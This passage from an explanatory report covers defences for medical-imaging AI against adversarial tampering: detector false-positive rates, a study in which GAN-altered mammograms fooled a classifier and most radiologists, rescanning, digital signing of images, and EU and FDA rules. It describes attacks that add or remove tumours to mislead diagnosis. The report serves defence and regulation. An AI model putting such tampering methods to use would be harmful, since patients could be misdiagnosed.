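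Comparing a detector's performance across patient groups means measuring its detection rate and false-positive rate separately in each group, at the cut-off the hospital will use. Each group also has to be large enough, because a detector that raises no false alarms in 50 patients could still have a true false-positive rate of about 6% in that group, twice the average of 3%. Distinguishing 6% from 3% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 300 clean scans from the group.

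### Asking a radiologist

The simplest response to an alarm is to have a radiologist read the scan. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that an attack that adds invisible noise may be easy for an expert to catch, because the software's wrong answer doesn't match what the image shows. They therefore studied a harder case, in which the attacker visibly changes what the scan shows.

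The researchers used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had breast cancer. They trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), the type of model behind MAD-GAN, to add cancerous tissue to normal mammograms and remove it from others. These changes are larger than the slight ones the detectors in the earlier sections look for. The altered images fooled a diagnostic classifier in 251 (69%) of the 363 cases it had originally classified correctly. Removing cancer fooled it in 42 of 44 cases, and adding cancer fooled it in 209 of 319.

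Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether each of 436 mammograms was real. Half were fake, but the radiologists did not know that. Next, they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its fake copy and the difference between them, before judging another 440 images. In the table, "real images doubted" includes the few that a radiologist was unsure about.

| Years of experience | Fakes spotted before training | Real images doubted before training | Fakes spotted after training | Real images doubted after training |
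|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 13 | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 12 | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| 7 | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| Less than 1 | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

A reader who guessed would doubt real and fake images equally often. The least experienced reader was barely better than guessing before training and worse afterwards. Training clearly helped only the reader with 12 years of experience. The reader with 13 years spotted more fakes after training but also doubted half of the real images. Experience did not predict success, since the best reader had seven years. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra false alarms may be tolerable because checking them is a small burden, but this would be harder to defend in a hospital, where nearly every image is real.

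Even that reader would not solve the base-rate problem. In a million clean scans, the noise test flags 30,000. If the reader doubted 6% of those, 1,800 false alarms would remain. The readers took between 51 and 136 minutes for the 436 images, or 7 to 19 seconds each. At that pace, checking 30,000 images would take about 60 to 160 hours. Fully diagnosing them would take 2,500 hours at five minutes per scan, an invented figure.

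The extra time would be worth it when the change is invisible, because the radiologist can still diagnose from the scan. But when the attacker has added or removed a tumour, the radiologist may miss the tampering and get the diagnosis wrong.

### Repeating the measurement

A second scan can help distinguish an attack from an unusual but unaltered image. If someone altered one stored file, a new scan should give a normal score and perhaps a different diagnosis. If the patient's anatomy or the scanner set off the alarm, the new scan should set it off again. This reasoning fails if the attacker controls the scanner, because the second scan would be altered too.

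Vital signs are easy to measure again. A nurse can take a pulse by hand or repeat a glucose test with a different meter before giving insulin. A second X-ray or CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation, which is hard to justify when 316 of 317 alarms are false. It makes more sense to fetch the original image from the scanner, if the scanner still has it, and compare it with the flagged file.

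### Signing images at the source

Comparing files is also the idea behind the fingerprints that Finlayson and colleagues suggested. A fingerprint, or hash, is not enough if the attacker can replace it along with the image. A digital signature closes that gap:

1. The scanner computes the hash of each image at capture.
2. It signs the hash with a private key, a secret number stored in the machine.
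3. Before the classifier reads the image, software computes the hash again and uses the scanner's public key to check it against the signature.

Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so an altered image fails the check however small or cleverly chosen the change is. Even an adaptive attacker who knows how the check works can't produce a valid signature for the altered image without the private key. The method needs no examples of attacks and no knowledge of the classifier. Images of a rare disease or from a new scanner with its own key cause no false alarms.

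Like a plain hash, a signature reveals only tampering that happens after it is created, so malware in the scanner could alter the image before then without being detected. Someone who steals the key can sign anything. A dishonest clinic is a particular problem if it signs images on its own computer instead of in the camera, because staff can edit them first.

Ordinary processing, such as compressing a file or removing the patient's name from it, also breaks the file's signature unless the software that makes the change checks the old signature and adds a new one. If this happened to one scan in 1,000, a million scans would produce 1,000 false alarms, as many as a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But these alarms would be much easier to resolve, because a log can show which program changed the file.

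Signing is therefore the better protection for images travelling from the scanner to the classifier. A detector is more useful against changes made before signing, and for images that arrive unsigned from older machines or other hospitals.

### What regulators ask

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems, which can include medical devices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page names adversarial examples and requires "where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them. The article sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate, although manufacturers must declare the classifier's accuracy in the instructions for use.

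A separate paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial causes of wrong outputs from natural ones, such as a change in the data. A new scanner would seem to fall under the paragraph on faults and an altered scan under the one on attacks, but a detector may be unable to tell the two apart.

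These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, set 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in products already covered by their own safety legislation. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists medical devices among these products and gives the previous start date as 2 August 2027. Systems already on the market by the new date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

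The rules might also change again before then. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), a Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to a different section of the AI Act's product list and reduce manufacturers' duties under the Act. Germany's association of technical inspection bodies warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (late September 2026) that the reform would take medical devices out of the Act.

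In the United States, the FDA's final guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends what manufacturers should document about security when they apply to sell a device. The security company Blue Goat Cyber notes that these recommendations are not binding, although a separate law sets security requirements for some devices. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. Blue Goat Cyber lists evasion, the use of adversarial inputs, among the draft's examples of AI risks that cyber threats can affect. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing the draft is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

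The FDA recommends measures including adversarial training, anomaly detection, input verification and cryptographic integrity checks, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. In its draft, the agency also asks manufacturers to describe any algorithm that checks the quality of input data and to explain how they chose any thresholds. A manufacturer that built an attack detector into its product would therefore probably have to justify the detector's cut-off.
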